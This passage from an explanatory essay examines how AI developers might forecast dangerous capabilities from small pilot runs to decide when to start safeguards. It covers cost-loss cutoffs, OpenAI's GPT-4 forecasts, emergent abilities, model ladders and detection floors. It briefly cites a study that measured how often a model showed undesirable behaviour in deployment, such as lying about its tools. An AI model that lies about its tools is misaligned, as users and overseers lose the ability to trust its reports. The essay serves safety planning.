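That is a real drawback, but in many false alarms the capability will still arrive, only later than forecast. A secure data centre is still useful if models cross the threshold two years late. A filter that starts too early is harder to defend, because it may block legitimate requests throughout those two years. Anthropic acknowledges that its own filter may block such requests. If the forecast falls, the developer could loosen the filter and keep the data centre. It would also help to tell the board beforehand that most alarms near a 10 per cent cutoff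 should turn out to be false.

*GenCast* notes that $C/L$ is the best cutoff only when the forecast probabilities are perfectly calibrated. If events forecast at 5 per cent happen 10 per cent of the time, a developer whose $C/L$ is 10 per cent should act when the forecast is 5 per cent. Users of weather forecasts can learn how far off the probabilities are from the forecaster's past performance.

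### Losses that nobody can price

The cutoff depends on $L$, and nobody can reliably estimate $L$ for a stolen model that helps somebody build a biological weapon. If $L$ is 2,000 instead of 20, the cutoff falls from 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent. No forecaster can credibly tell a 0.1 per cent chance of this from a 1 per cent chance, so the developer would protect nearly every model and the forecast would hardly affect the decision.

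The safeguard's effectiveness is also uncertain. Some experts RAND interviewed thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. If $e$ is 0.05 instead of 0.5, the cutoff in the original example rises to 100 per cent, and no forecast justifies the expense.

People who can't agree on $L$ may still agree on a decision by running the calculation backwards. If the forecast is 25 per cent, they only have to decide whether the avoidable loss is more than four times the cost. They can also work out the loss that a given cutoff implies. For a half-effective safeguard, a cutoff of 50 per cent makes sense only if the loss is four times the cost. A company that calls the same harm catastrophic elsewhere would have trouble defending that cutoff.

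The cutoff also depends on whose loss goes into the formula. The developer pays for the safeguard, but most of the harm would fall on other people. If the developer counts only the tenth of the loss it would bear itself, $L$ is 2 and the cutoff is again 100 per cent. This is a good reason to decide, before anyone sees the forecast, who will set the cutoff.

### Competitors who do not act

Ladish guesses that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget, though he does not consider the estimate well calibrated. A company that paid this while its rivals did not would fall behind, which he calls a tragedy of the commons. Falling behind adds to $C$ in the formula. Rivals can also reduce $e$, because a safeguard prevents less harm when attackers can get the same ability from a rival's unprotected model. If $e$ falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the cutoff rises to 50 per cent, and work on the nine-month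 safeguard starts in month 18.

This objection is weaker for the company in the lead. Until a rival catches up, thieves cannot get the same ability elsewhere, so protecting the weights keeps most of its value. For other companies, the obvious remedy is to share the cost or have every company act at once. Ladish favours a partnership between government and industry. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, proposes that the White House coordinate a security effort over two to three years, partly to make SL5 an option.

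### Starting with the cheap part

A developer can also divide a safeguard into stages, much as flood-relief agencies do, and give each stage its own cutoff. Suppose that SL5 takes 30 months to prepare and 6 months to switch on, and that preparation costs 0.1 a month while the full system costs 1. In each month after a crossing, the full system avoids a loss of 10 at a running cost of 1, so preparation makes possible a net saving of 9. Preparation is therefore worth starting once the chance of a crossing within the next 36 months reaches $0.1/9$, or about 1 per cent. The developer starts switching the system on only when the chance of a crossing within 6 months reaches 10 per cent, which happens in month 6 of the earlier forecast. To be ready by then, it would have needed to start preparing two years ago.

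RAND gives similar advice without the arithmetic. It generally recommends completing one security level before investing in the next, but a company that needs several levels within a few years may have to identify the slow measures in the higher levels and start them immediately.

Staging also partly addresses the complaint about false alarms, since a mistaken forecast wastes only the money spent on the early stages. How much this helps depends on what those stages cost. Talking to chip makers and drawing up plans for a site probably cost little compared with a training run. But preparing for SL5 also means building facilities and buying hardware, and a company is unlikely to pay for those on a 1 per cent chance.

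## Predicting a large training run from small ones: the GPT-4 case

The cost-loss rule requires a probability to compare with the cutoff. A developer can try to estimate this probability for a planned model from pilot runs, and OpenAI's work on GPT-4, released in March 2023, is probably the best-known attempt. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two forecasts that the company made from much smaller models, one of GPT-4's final loss and one of its success at writing short computer programs. Both were largely accurate, but neither concerned a dangerous ability.

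OpenAI wanted predictable training mainly for engineering reasons. A developer can't tune a model of GPT-4's size by trial and error, so it has to choose settings using small runs and trust that they will work for the large one. In its launch announcement, OpenAI wrote that it had rebuilt its training system over two years and had trained GPT-3.5, GPT-4's predecessor, as a first test. The test exposed bugs, and after OpenAI fixed them, GPT-4 became its first large model whose training performance it could accurately predict.

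### The loss forecast

OpenAI fitted a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's loss to its training compute:

$$L(C) = aC^{b} + c.$$

Here $L$ is the final loss and $C$ is the compute. The constant $c$ is the irreducible loss, which remains even with unlimited compute because text often has several reasonable continuations, and even a perfect predictor could not always pick the one the author chose. The term $aC^{b}$ is the loss that more compute can remove, and it shrinks as $C$ grows because $b$ is negative. OpenAI's graphs set GPT-4's compute to 1, and in those units $a$ is GPT-4's remaining removable loss.

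Suppose three pilot runs use $10^{-8}$, $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-4}$ of GPT-4's compute and end with losses of 4.2, 2.6 and 1.8. The loss falls by 1.6 and then by 0.8, so each hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss half as much as the one before. Two more hundredfold increases reach GPT-4's compute and should lower the loss by another 0.4 and 0.2, to 1.2. The fitted constants are $a = 0.2$, $b \approx -0.15$ and $c = 1.0$.

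The forecast is sensitive to both the formula and the data. A forecaster who left out $c$ and extended the last two results as a simple power law would predict a loss of 0.86, which is below the floor. If a bug raised the largest pilot's loss from 1.80 to 1.85, the full formula would predict 1.33 instead of 1.2. Using more than three pilots reduces the effect of an error in one of them, but a bug that affects all of them would still distort the curve.

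OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final loss from small training runs that used at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute. It measured loss on its internal codebase, which was not in the training data. It made the prediction shortly after the main run started, without using any partial results, and reported that the curve fitted to the small runs predicted the final loss "with high accuracy".

This result supports OpenAI's 2026 proposal to base capability thresholds on perplexity, since perplexity follows directly from loss. However, outsiders can't check a loss on a private codebase, and a public text could end up in the training data. *GPT 4.5*, a page of annotated quotations from OpenAI's 2025 talk about training that model, includes a warning that if the test text is too similar to the training data, a change that makes a model memorise better will seem to make it smarter. The speakers still considered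 the internal codebase their best test. For a threshold that applies to several companies, an independent auditor would probably have to keep a secret text and test every model on it.

### From loss to working programs

OpenAI also forecast results on HumanEval, a benchmark in which a model writes Python functions. The pass rate on a problem is the share of the model's attempts that work. OpenAI found that pass rates approximately followed

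$$-\mathbb{E}_P[\log(\text{pass rate}(C))] = \alpha C^{-k},$$

where $\alpha$ and $k$ are positive constants. To calculate the left side, a researcher takes the logarithm of the pass rate on each problem in a group $P$, averages the results and reverses the sign. The value is zero if the model always succeeds and grows as it fails more often.

For example, a small model might pass one problem 50 per cent of the time and another 2 per cent of the time. The negative natural logarithms of these pass rates are 0.69 and 3.91, which average 2.30, the same as if the model passed both problems 10 per cent of the time. If $k = 0.1$, a thousandfold increase in compute halves the average to 1.15, the same as if the model passed both problems about 32 per cent of the time.

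The pilot runs for this forecast used at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI registered its predictions before training ended, using only information available before it began. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It published a graph only for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. It described the other five predictions as almost as good, without giving figures. The main exception it named was the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

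That exception is the less dangerous kind of error for a forecast trigger, because an overestimate starts a safeguard too early. But it suggests that a forecast can fail even where the small models give plenty of data. The registration seems to have been internal, so outsiders learned of the forecasts and the results at the same time and had to trust OpenAI that the forecasts came first.

### The problems left out

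The formula fails if a model never solves a problem, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. OpenAI therefore restricted the fit to problems that every model in it had solved at least once in a large number of attempts. If a pilot model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts on average and the developer samples 1,000, there is about a 90 per cent chance that the developer sees no success and has to leave the problem out.

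This is a sensible way to fit a curve, but it removes the problems that most resemble a dangerous ability about to appear, where all the pilots may fail while the large model succeeds. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-4.5 completed 2 per cent of a set of professional-level hacking challenges, with 12 attempts at each. A pilot with a thousandth of its compute would probably have completed none, leaving nothing to extrapolate with this formula. Later methods try to find a signal in such near-zero results.

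Even a visible trend across small models can produce a wrong forecast. The Inverse Scaling Prize was a competition to find tasks on which larger models do worse. In one winning task, Hindsight Neglect, a model has to judge whether a bet was a good decision given the odds, regardless of how it turned out. Accuracy fell as models grew, so anyone extending the trend would have expected GPT-4 to do poorly, but GPT-4 reversed it. OpenAI presented this as an example of a capability that remained hard to predict. If a dangerous ability behaved the same way, a developer would see scores fall across its small training runs and conclude that it had no reason to prepare.

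OpenAI relied on tests of GPT-4 itself to find dangerous abilities, and engaged more than 50 experts in areas such as cybersecurity and biological risk to help. Their work led to new safeguards. For instance, OpenAI collected extra data to make GPT-4 better at refusing requests about how to synthesise dangerous chemicals. OpenAI did not report a forecast of any dangerous ability, and no safeguard depended on the two forecasts it made.

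A forecast could have given more notice. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later, so a forecast made when training began would have come more than seven months before public access. That might be long enough to build a filter. Weight security has to be ready by the end of training, so the forecast would have left only the length of the run to prepare it.

### How far one success generalises

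GPT-4 is a single model, and other researchers have had less success with similar methods. *Rethinking Conventional Wisdom in Machine Learning* (2024) applied the same loss formula to two ways of training a model. One departed from its predicted curve before compute had grown tenfold beyond the fitted runs, and the other before compute had grown thirtyfold. OpenAI's forecast covered a factor of at least 10,000. Much of the difference may be because OpenAI spent years making small and large runs behave alike. If so, the accuracy depends on OpenAI's training system, and a developer that changes its methods between the small runs and the main run can't count on it.

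The HumanEval forecast also covered an unusually wide gap in compute. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) backtested pass-rate forecasts by using smaller training runs to predict the known result of a larger one. With one or 100 attempts per problem, the forecasts were reliable only if the largest pilot had at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. With 10,000 attempts, the threshold was about a thirtieth. OpenAI's largest HumanEval pilot had at most a thousandth, so its forecast may have been accurate partly because of luck or the choice of problems. A developer that followed the stricter threshold would use about 3 per cent as much compute on its largest pilot as on the main run, which seems reasonable if the forecast decides when a safeguard starts.

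OpenAI's curves also produced single values, whereas a forecast trigger needs a probability. Suppose the curve predicts a pass rate of 32 per cent and the dangerous level is 50 per cent. To estimate the chance of a crossing, the developer has to know how often such forecasts are too low by 18 points or more. One model isn't enough to show this, but a series of forecasts registered before training and compared with the results could be.

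### Forecasts from outside OpenAI

Outsiders who tried to predict GPT-4's performance also had to guess its training compute. *GPT-4 Predictions*, a post from February 2023, estimated the compute from what was known about OpenAI's hardware and used scaling laws to convert it into a loss. It then used the scores of older models to convert the loss into a score on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The post predicted 79.4 per cent, and GPT-4 scored 86.4 per cent.

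How good this forecast was depends on how one measures the error. The predicted score was only 8 per cent below the true one. But it implied that GPT-4 would get 20.6 per cent of the questions wrong, when the real figure was 13.6 per cent, so it predicted about 50 per cent more mistakes than the model made. If a developer had set a threshold at 85 per cent, a trigger based only on this central prediction would not have fired, even though GPT-4 went on to cross the threshold. Part of the error probably came from the post's estimate of GPT-4's training compute, since a later outside estimate was about four times as high. OpenAI did not have this problem because it knew its own compute and training data.

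Other predictions are less useful for setting triggers. One of seven "dark predictions" in a Communications of the ACM article was that GPT-4 still would not really understand the world. Such a claim is hard to score because people disagree about what counts as understanding.

*How well did Manifold predict GPT-4?*, by an employee of the prediction-market site Manifold, looks at bets on GPT-4's launch date. The price jumped after a Microsoft Germany executive mentioned on 9 March that the release was imminent. GPT-4 came out five days later. Another market stayed at 50 to 60 per cent on whether Microsoft's Bing chatbot was already running on GPT-4, which it was. Traders in the first market seem to have been reacting to a leak, which gave very little notice and no information about what the model could do.

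### The promise to register predictions

In the 2023 report, OpenAI said it planned to "register performance predictions across various capabilities before large model training begins" and hoped this would become a common goal in the field. It called accurate prediction important for safety. In the launch announcement, it said it also wanted to predict capabilities "increasingly far in advance".

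There is little public evidence that OpenAI carried out this plan. A few web searches and a reading of the first third of the GPT-4.5 system card turned up no published forecast, made before training, of a later model's capabilities. The search did not cover most of OpenAI's later system cards, so such a forecast may exist. Slides from Hot Chips (2024), a computer chip conference, still illustrated predictable scaling with the graphs from the GPT-4 report.

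GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025 as its largest model so far, was an obvious opportunity to publish a forecast and test it. Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, told Big Technology hours before the release that the model was "the point that lies at that next order of magnitude". But OpenAI had not published a forecast beforehand, so outsiders could not check whether the model performed as the company had expected. The system card describes automated tests for dangerous abilities throughout training, which can detect early that a model has crossed a capability threshold but do not predict that it will.

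OpenAI staff seem to have kept predicting loss. In the talk quoted in *GPT 4.5*, a speaker said test loss was predictable but called the way lower loss turns into greater intelligence "mysterious". Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a machine-made summary of the same talk, quotes the team as saying that the model had nuanced abilities that "were not in anyone's bingo card". If the quotation is accurate, the model's abilities surprised even OpenAI's own staff, despite good loss forecasts.

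Commercial secrecy may be one reason for the silence, since OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, data and training compute partly because of competition. But the company still published its 2023 curves, which showed compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's. It could do the same for a later model, or give an auditor a sealed forecast before training.

Forecasting has also become harder as training has changed. GPT-4's exam results seemed to come mainly from pre-training, which the pilots imitated. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, OpenAI put more of its effort into scaling post-training for GPT-5 because it gave better returns. Pilots that cover only pre-training would miss any abilities that post-training adds.

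The closest thing to the promised forecasts concerns behaviour rather than capabilities. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), researchers registered predictions of how often GPT-5.4 Thinking would show 20 kinds of undesirable behaviour in real use, such as lying about its tools. They made the predictions by having the new model respond to earlier users' conversations and counting the failures. Across these predictions and retrospective ones for other models, the median error was a factor of 1.5. The registered predictions show that OpenAI can commit to numbers before a release and publish the comparison later. But the method requires a trained model, so a developer can't use it to decide which safeguards to start before training.

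## Predicting performance on tasks, and abilities that appear suddenly

A developer that can forecast loss still has to convert that into a forecast of downstream capability, meaning performance on tasks that people care about. This is hard because loss is an average over an enormous amount of text, very little of which involves, say, exploiting software flaws. When loss falls slightly, performance on one task may not change while performance on another rises a lot. The developer has to estimate the relationship between loss and task performance from its pilot runs, then assume that it still holds at losses lower than any of those runs reached.

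### Sudden jumps and the way researchers score answers

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. As training compute increases, scores on tasks that need such an ability stay near the level of guessing and then rise steeply. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, models trained with about $10^{22}$ operations did no better than guessing, while models trained with $3 \times 10^{23}$ to $5 \times 10^{23}$ did much better. A developer whose pilot models were all trained with fewer than $10^{22}$ operations would have had only flat scores to extrapolate from.

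Experts can misjudge why a model's performance isn't improving with scale. GPT-3 performed at chance on Word in Context, which tests whether a model understands what a word means in a particular sentence. Its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause and proposed trying a different kind of model. Google's PaLM later beat chance with the same basic design and about eight times GPT-3's compute.

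Techniques for improving a model's performance can also be emergent. Wei and colleagues report that asking a model to write out intermediate steps improved its answers only if the model was trained with about $10^{23}$ operations or more. A developer who tried this on small pilot models would conclude that it was useless and might leave it out of the forecast for the large model.

Many of these jumps may come from the scoring, as Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and a model gets credit only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability $p$, and mistakes are independent, its score is $p^{10}$.

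| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 2.0 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 1.0 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

Longer answers make the jump sharper. With fifty tokens, the same four accuracies give scores of about 0.001, 0.5, 8 and 61 per cent. A researcher who saw only these scores would think the ability had appeared suddenly, although the model had been making steadily fewer mistakes. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that real mistakes are not independent, but they found the same pattern in four GPT-3 models doing arithmetic. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, they saw steady improvement instead of jumps. When they used more test questions, even the smallest model was right more often than chance.

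They also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests on which other researchers had identified jumps by hand. Over 92 per cent of the jumps occurred under just two scoring rules. One requires an exact match, and the other gives credit only if the option the model rates most likely is correct. This is hard to interpret without knowing how many tests use those rules. Their other result is more convincing. They rescored the outputs of one family of models, LaMDA, on tests where it had shown jumps, and the jumps disappeared under a different scoring rule.

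Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. On six BIG-Bench tests, they found that small models were already giving more probability to the right answer while their scores stayed flat. But they pointed out that this does not show at what scale the score will rise. They also saw jumps on multiple-choice tests, where mistakes cannot build up over a long answer.

For multiple-choice tests, Schaeffer and colleagues replaced right-or-wrong scoring with the Brier score. It adds up the squared gaps between the probability a model gives each option and the truth (1 for the right option, 0 for the others), so lower is better. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) objects that this score can improve without the model learning anything about the questions. Suppose each question has four options, and each option is correct equally often. A model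 that always puts all its probability on the first option scores 1.5 on average, and a model that gives every option 25 per cent scores 0.75. The second model's score is half the first's, although neither model can tell a right answer from a wrong one.

According to that paper, as quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), abilities emerge when pre-training loss reaches a "tipping point", and the tipping point remains under continuous scoring rules. If so, a developer that knew the tipping point for a dangerous ability could use its loss forecast to predict when a model would reach it. OpenAI's proposal to base thresholds on perplexity would then make sense. But the tipping point is hard to find before any model has reached it.

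*Small-Scale Experiments* (August 2026) concludes that well-chosen scoring rules can remove some but not all of the irregularity. A developer should therefore try several scoring rules on its pilots before deciding that an ability is unpredictable, though it may find that none works.

### When only a complete answer counts

A safeguard may still have to respond to the all-or-nothing score, because a program that exploits a software flaw may not run if one token is wrong, and an attacker gets little from a program that is 95 per cent correct. The developer can use per-token accuracy to see that a jump is coming, but what attackers can do still increases suddenly.

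Suppose that three pilots of increasing size have per-token accuracies of 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95. The error rate halves each time, so the developer predicts an accuracy of 0.975 for the next model, which gives it a 78 per cent chance of getting a ten-token answer entirely right. If the true accuracy is 0.96, the chance is 66 per cent, and the forecast is tolerably close. For a hundred-token answer, however, the forecast is 8 per cent and the true chance is 1.7 per cent. A small error in predicting per-token accuracy has made the forecast that matters, the chance of an entirely correct answer, almost five times too high.

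How accurate an answer must be depends on who is using the model. At a per-token accuracy of 0.90, a ten-token answer is entirely right 35 per cent of the time, but has at most one mistake 74 per cent of the time. An expert who can spot and repair one mistake would therefore benefit from a much weaker model than a novice would need. A developer has to decide whether its threshold concerns experts or novices before choosing what to forecast.

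### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

Many benchmarks use multiple-choice questions because they are easy to mark, but scores on them are hard to forecast. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) looked for the step in scoring at which results stop following training compute. They tested five families of open models, none larger than 13 billion parameters, on twelve benchmarks. For each question, they measured how strongly the models' results correlated with their training compute.

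ARC Challenge is a set of science questions. On about 90 per cent of them, the logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute. That share fell to about 40 per cent when the researchers considered only the listed options and rescaled their probabilities to add up to one. It fell further when they marked each answer as right or wrong.

Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because they also depend on how the model spreads probability over the wrong options. If a model gives the right option a probability of 0.4, it answers correctly when each of the three wrong options gets 0.2, but incorrectly when one of them gets 0.6. A forecaster who predicts the 0.4 perfectly therefore still doesn't know the score, and the uncertainty does not simply cancel out over many questions.

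Using the Brier score barely improved predictions, although three of the same researchers had used it a year earlier to make sudden jumps in performance disappear. The two findings are compatible because a smooth curve can still be hard to extrapolate. One possible remedy is to forecast the probability of every wrong option on every question. Early evidence suggests this might be feasible, but for a given probability on the right option, the probability on the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

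### Model ladders

Forecasters have had some success by adding a step between compute and the score. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, trained a "ladder" of sixteen small models to predict how two larger models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, would do on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. The small models came in four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with four amounts of training data for each size. Training all sixteen took less than 1 per cent of the compute used to train the two larger models.

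Their first step predicts a model's task loss, which is its error on the correct answers to a benchmark's questions, from its number of parameters $N$ and training tokens $D$:

$$L(N,D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E.$$

The second step converts task loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve:

$$\text{Accuracy}(L) = \frac{a}{1+e^{-k(L-L_0)}} + b.$$

A weak model has a high loss and guesses, so it lies on the flat lower end of the S. Accuracy climbs as loss falls past $L_0$ and then levels off. Every letter except $L$, $N$ and $D$ is a constant that the researchers fitted to the ladder, separately for each benchmark. They had about 1,400 data points for the second step because they also tested snapshots from partway through each small run.

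The forecasts for the 13-billion-parameter model came out as follows.

| Benchmark | Forecast accuracy | Actual accuracy | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 51.3% | 51.6% | −0.3 |
| PIQA | 82.1% | 83.0% | −0.9 |
| Social IQa | 59.9% | 61.6% | −1.7 |
| HellaSwag | 85.3% | 83.2% | +2.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | 77.6% | 74.1% | +3.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.9% | 48.6% | −3.7 |
| ARC-Easy | 77.2% | 87.2% | −10.0 |
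| ARC-Challenge | 52.7% | 63.8% | −11.1 |

Half of these errors are small enough for a forecast trigger with a modest margin. But six of the eight forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous direction. If a developer had set a threshold at 60 per cent on ARC-Challenge, the central forecast would have fallen well short of firing the trigger, but the model would have crossed the threshold. Bhagia and colleagues found that forecasts tended to be worst on benchmarks whose scores varied more between neighbouring snapshots of a run. A developer could measure this variation and leave a wider margin where it is large.

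The researchers also chose tests on which small models make visible progress. They dropped two benchmarks because the ladder's scores did not rise steadily. They had each model rate the full text of every option instead of naming a letter, because models can't reliably answer with a letter until they have several billion parameters. These choices are reasonable for predicting general quality, but a developer forecasting a particular dangerous ability may not have an easier format to switch to.

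Building a ladder also requires the recipe for the planned model. Observational scaling laws, a method Ruan and colleagues proposed in 2024, avoid this by using models that already exist. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, describe the method as exploiting correlations between many families of models. It infers hidden variables that stand in for scale and uses them to predict performance on a task. Outsiders could do this with public models, without training anything. However, the correlations come from past models, and a model built with a new recipe may not follow them.

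### How often the curve fits

Successful predictions on a few benchmarks do not show how many benchmarks are predictable. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported good results. Performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them (39 per cent). On the others, it jumped, fell as models improved, changed direction, was too noisy, or showed no trend.

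The 39 per cent figure probably understates how many tasks a careful developer could predict. It is the share of tasks on which performance followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. Tasks on which performance jumped count as failures, even though the S-shaped curve of a model ladder might describe them. Lourie and colleagues also say that better techniques may overcome some of these problems. Their figure is still a good reason not to assume that an untested ability will be predictable.

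Small changes in an experiment can also alter the trend. On CommonsenseQA, scores rose and fell as models grew in one study but followed a clean curve in another, which differed in details such as the number of answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one study missed the trend that the other found because its models' losses covered too narrow a range. BoolQ was one of the two benchmarks that Bhagia and colleagues dropped, possibly for a similar reason. A developer that sees no trend in its pilots should therefore check whether the pilots differ enough in quality to reveal one.

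Training data seem to matter more than most other differences between models. When Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on different collections of text, changing the text used to measure loss could reverse which collection looked better. *Small-Scale Experiments* reports a finding that pre-training loss corresponds to capability if the training data stay the same, even when developers change the model's size, its architecture or the way it splits text into tokens. This gives a developer forecasting its own model an advantage over an outsider comparing models from several companies. It also suggests that a forecast trigger should require a developer to rerun its pilots if it later changes its training data.

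### When the pilots never succeed

All these methods need pilots that show some progress, but every pilot may fail at the hardest dangerous tasks. If they all fail, what the developer can conclude depends on how many times it tried.

Suppose a pilot fails a task in all of $n$ independent tries. If its true success rate is $p$, the chance of this happening is $(1-p)^n$. The largest rate that is still plausible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, makes that chance 5 per cent:

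$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

This is the detection floor. A model that fails all of 100 attempts could still have a true success rate as high as about 3 per cent, and one that fails all of 1,000 could have a rate as high as about 0.3 per cent. GPT-4.5 had 12 attempts at each hacking challenge. If it failed all 12, its true success rate on that challenge could still be as high as 22 per cent (so few attempts require the exact formula).

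An attacker who can check each attempt automatically can keep trying. After $n$ failures in testing, a developer can't rule out that an attacker with $n$ tries would have a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. To be confident that an attacker with 100 tries has at most a 5 per cent chance, the developer would need almost 6,000 failures in a row. Even then, the result would apply only to the prompts and tools the testers used.

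In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) measured very low success rates by having a model attempt each problem until it succeeded, up to 100,000 times, and dividing the number of successes by the number of tries. Small models that would have scored zero on an ordinary test succeeded about once in 100,000 tries, and the success rate rose steadily with model size. The researchers used models of up to 1.5 billion parameters to predict the results of one with 2.4 billion.

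The best of their four forecasts put the pass rate on HumanEval, OpenAI's programming benchmark, at 5.987 per cent. The true rate was 5.990 per cent, so the error was only 0.05 per cent of the true value. The other three errors were about 2, 3 and 19 per cent, and on the test with the largest error a simpler version of the method did better. The target model had only about 2.6 times the compute of the largest pilot, so the experiment gives little evidence about how well the method would predict the performance of a model a hundred or a thousand times larger.

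Repeated sampling also works only for tasks that a model can't pass by guessing. On a four-option question, guessing succeeds 25 per cent of the time, which would hide an improvement of 1 in 100,000. Each answer must be easy to check as well, which is realistic for a program that either runs or crashes but hardly for advice that an expert has to test in a laboratory.

If a developer assumes a growth formula, it can use a pilot model's repeated failures to estimate a rough upper limit on the large model's pass rate. If $k = 0.1$ in the pass-rate formula that OpenAI used for GPT-4, a thousandfold increase in compute halves the negative logarithm of the pass rate. After 100 failures on a problem, the pilot's pass rate is at most about 3 per cent, and the limit for a model with a thousand times the compute is about 17 per cent. After 100,000 failures, the limits are about 0.003 per cent for the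 pilot and 0.5 per cent for the larger model. Testing the smaller model more can therefore make the forecast for the larger one much tighter.

The weak point is the assumed growth, because the developer has to take $k$ from problems that the pilots can solve, and success on harder problems may grow at a different rate. Hu and colleagues tested eight tasks in which a model has to pick up an unusual pattern from examples. On five of them, success grew faster than the formula allows, so a ceiling based on the formula would have been too low. On the other three, the smallest models sometimes failed all 100,000 tries.

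The researchers showed that having to complete several reasoning steps would not explain the acceleration. If each step follows the formula, success on the whole task should grow more slowly than the formula predicts, because the hardest step limits it. They suggested instead that a model may contain more than one mechanism for the same task, and that a stronger one takes over as models grow. They tested this only loosely, by showing that it fits the curves. If they are right, early progress may come from a mechanism that stops mattering before models reach the dangerous level.

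### Fine-tuning small models to find the tipping point

Snell and colleagues found a way to estimate a tipping point from models that have not reached it. They fine-tuned weak models by training them further on examples of the task. After fine-tuning, the jump in performance came at a higher loss, so weaker models already showed it. Using more examples moved the jump to a still higher loss. The researchers measured this shift for different numbers of examples and extended the pattern down to the few examples that a user might put in a prompt. This gave them an estimate of the tipping point for a model without fine-tuning.

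They describe performance as flat until a model's loss $L$ falls below the tipping point $E$ and rising in a straight line after that:

$$\text{Performance} = A\max(E - L,\, 0) + B.$$

Here $B$ is the performance expected from guessing and $A$ is the speed of improvement. With $D$ fine-tuning examples, the tipping point follows $E(D) = k(\log D)^{\alpha} + C$, where $k$, $\alpha$ and $C$ are fitted constants.

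To test the method, they used snapshots of an open model with 3 billion parameters, which performed at or near chance on four benchmarks. They compared the predicted tipping points with the results of models with 7 and 13 billion parameters from the same family, and all four predictions fell within 0.1 of the true loss. They then removed the strongest snapshots to see how early they could have made a successful prediction. On MMLU, they could have made one from snapshots trained with 4.3 times less compute than the first model past the tipping point. The figure was 3.9 on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, and only 2.3 and 1.9 on the other two benchmarks.

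A factor of four is much less than the factor of a thousand in compute over which OpenAI forecast GPT-4's programming score, but OpenAI's pilot models could already solve the problems in that forecast. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy called for full tests after effective compute grew by a factor of four. The method could therefore have covered the gap between two rounds of tests for half of the benchmarks, but its forecasts would come far too late for weight security.

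The method is useful for a forecast trigger partly because it gives a probability for each possible tipping point. On MMLU and GSM8K, most of the probability lay close to the true tipping point, with a moderate tail towards later ones. A developer could combine these probabilities with its loss forecast and compare the result directly with the cutoff.

Snell and colleagues also tried a harder task, the programming benchmark APPS, on which the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16 per cent of the problems. They predicted that the jump would come at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. Testing this would have required a much larger Llama 2 model, so the result shows that the method can produce a forecast for a difficult task, but not that the forecast is right. They warn that fine-tuning may work less well when a model has to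 combine many skills, as an agent does. To forecast a dangerous ability, a developer would also need training examples of the ability it wants to prevent.

Developers can also predict an ability less directly by giving small models a simpler task whose scores correlate with the later ability. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this as using proxy tasks. This avoids collecting dangerous training data, but the developer has to know that the correlation will hold for an ability no model has yet shown.

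### Identical runs with different results

Developers usually train one pilot model at each size, so they can't see how much results vary with the random seed. The seed is a number that determines a model's random starting weights and the order in which it sees its training data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) changed only the seed and found that otherwise identical runs could differ in whether they gained an ability.

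In one experiment, researchers trained hundreds of small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At some sizes, the models split into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that failed. The share that succeeded rose gradually with model size. A researcher who trained only one model at each size would often have seen a sudden jump, because the run at one size happened to fail and the run at the next happened to succeed.

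The split remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure of error, so all-or-nothing scoring did not cause it. This counts against the view that a better scoring rule will always reveal a smooth trend. They also found that some models could learn the task at sizes well below the point where most did, so one failed pilot doesn't show that models of that size can't have the ability.

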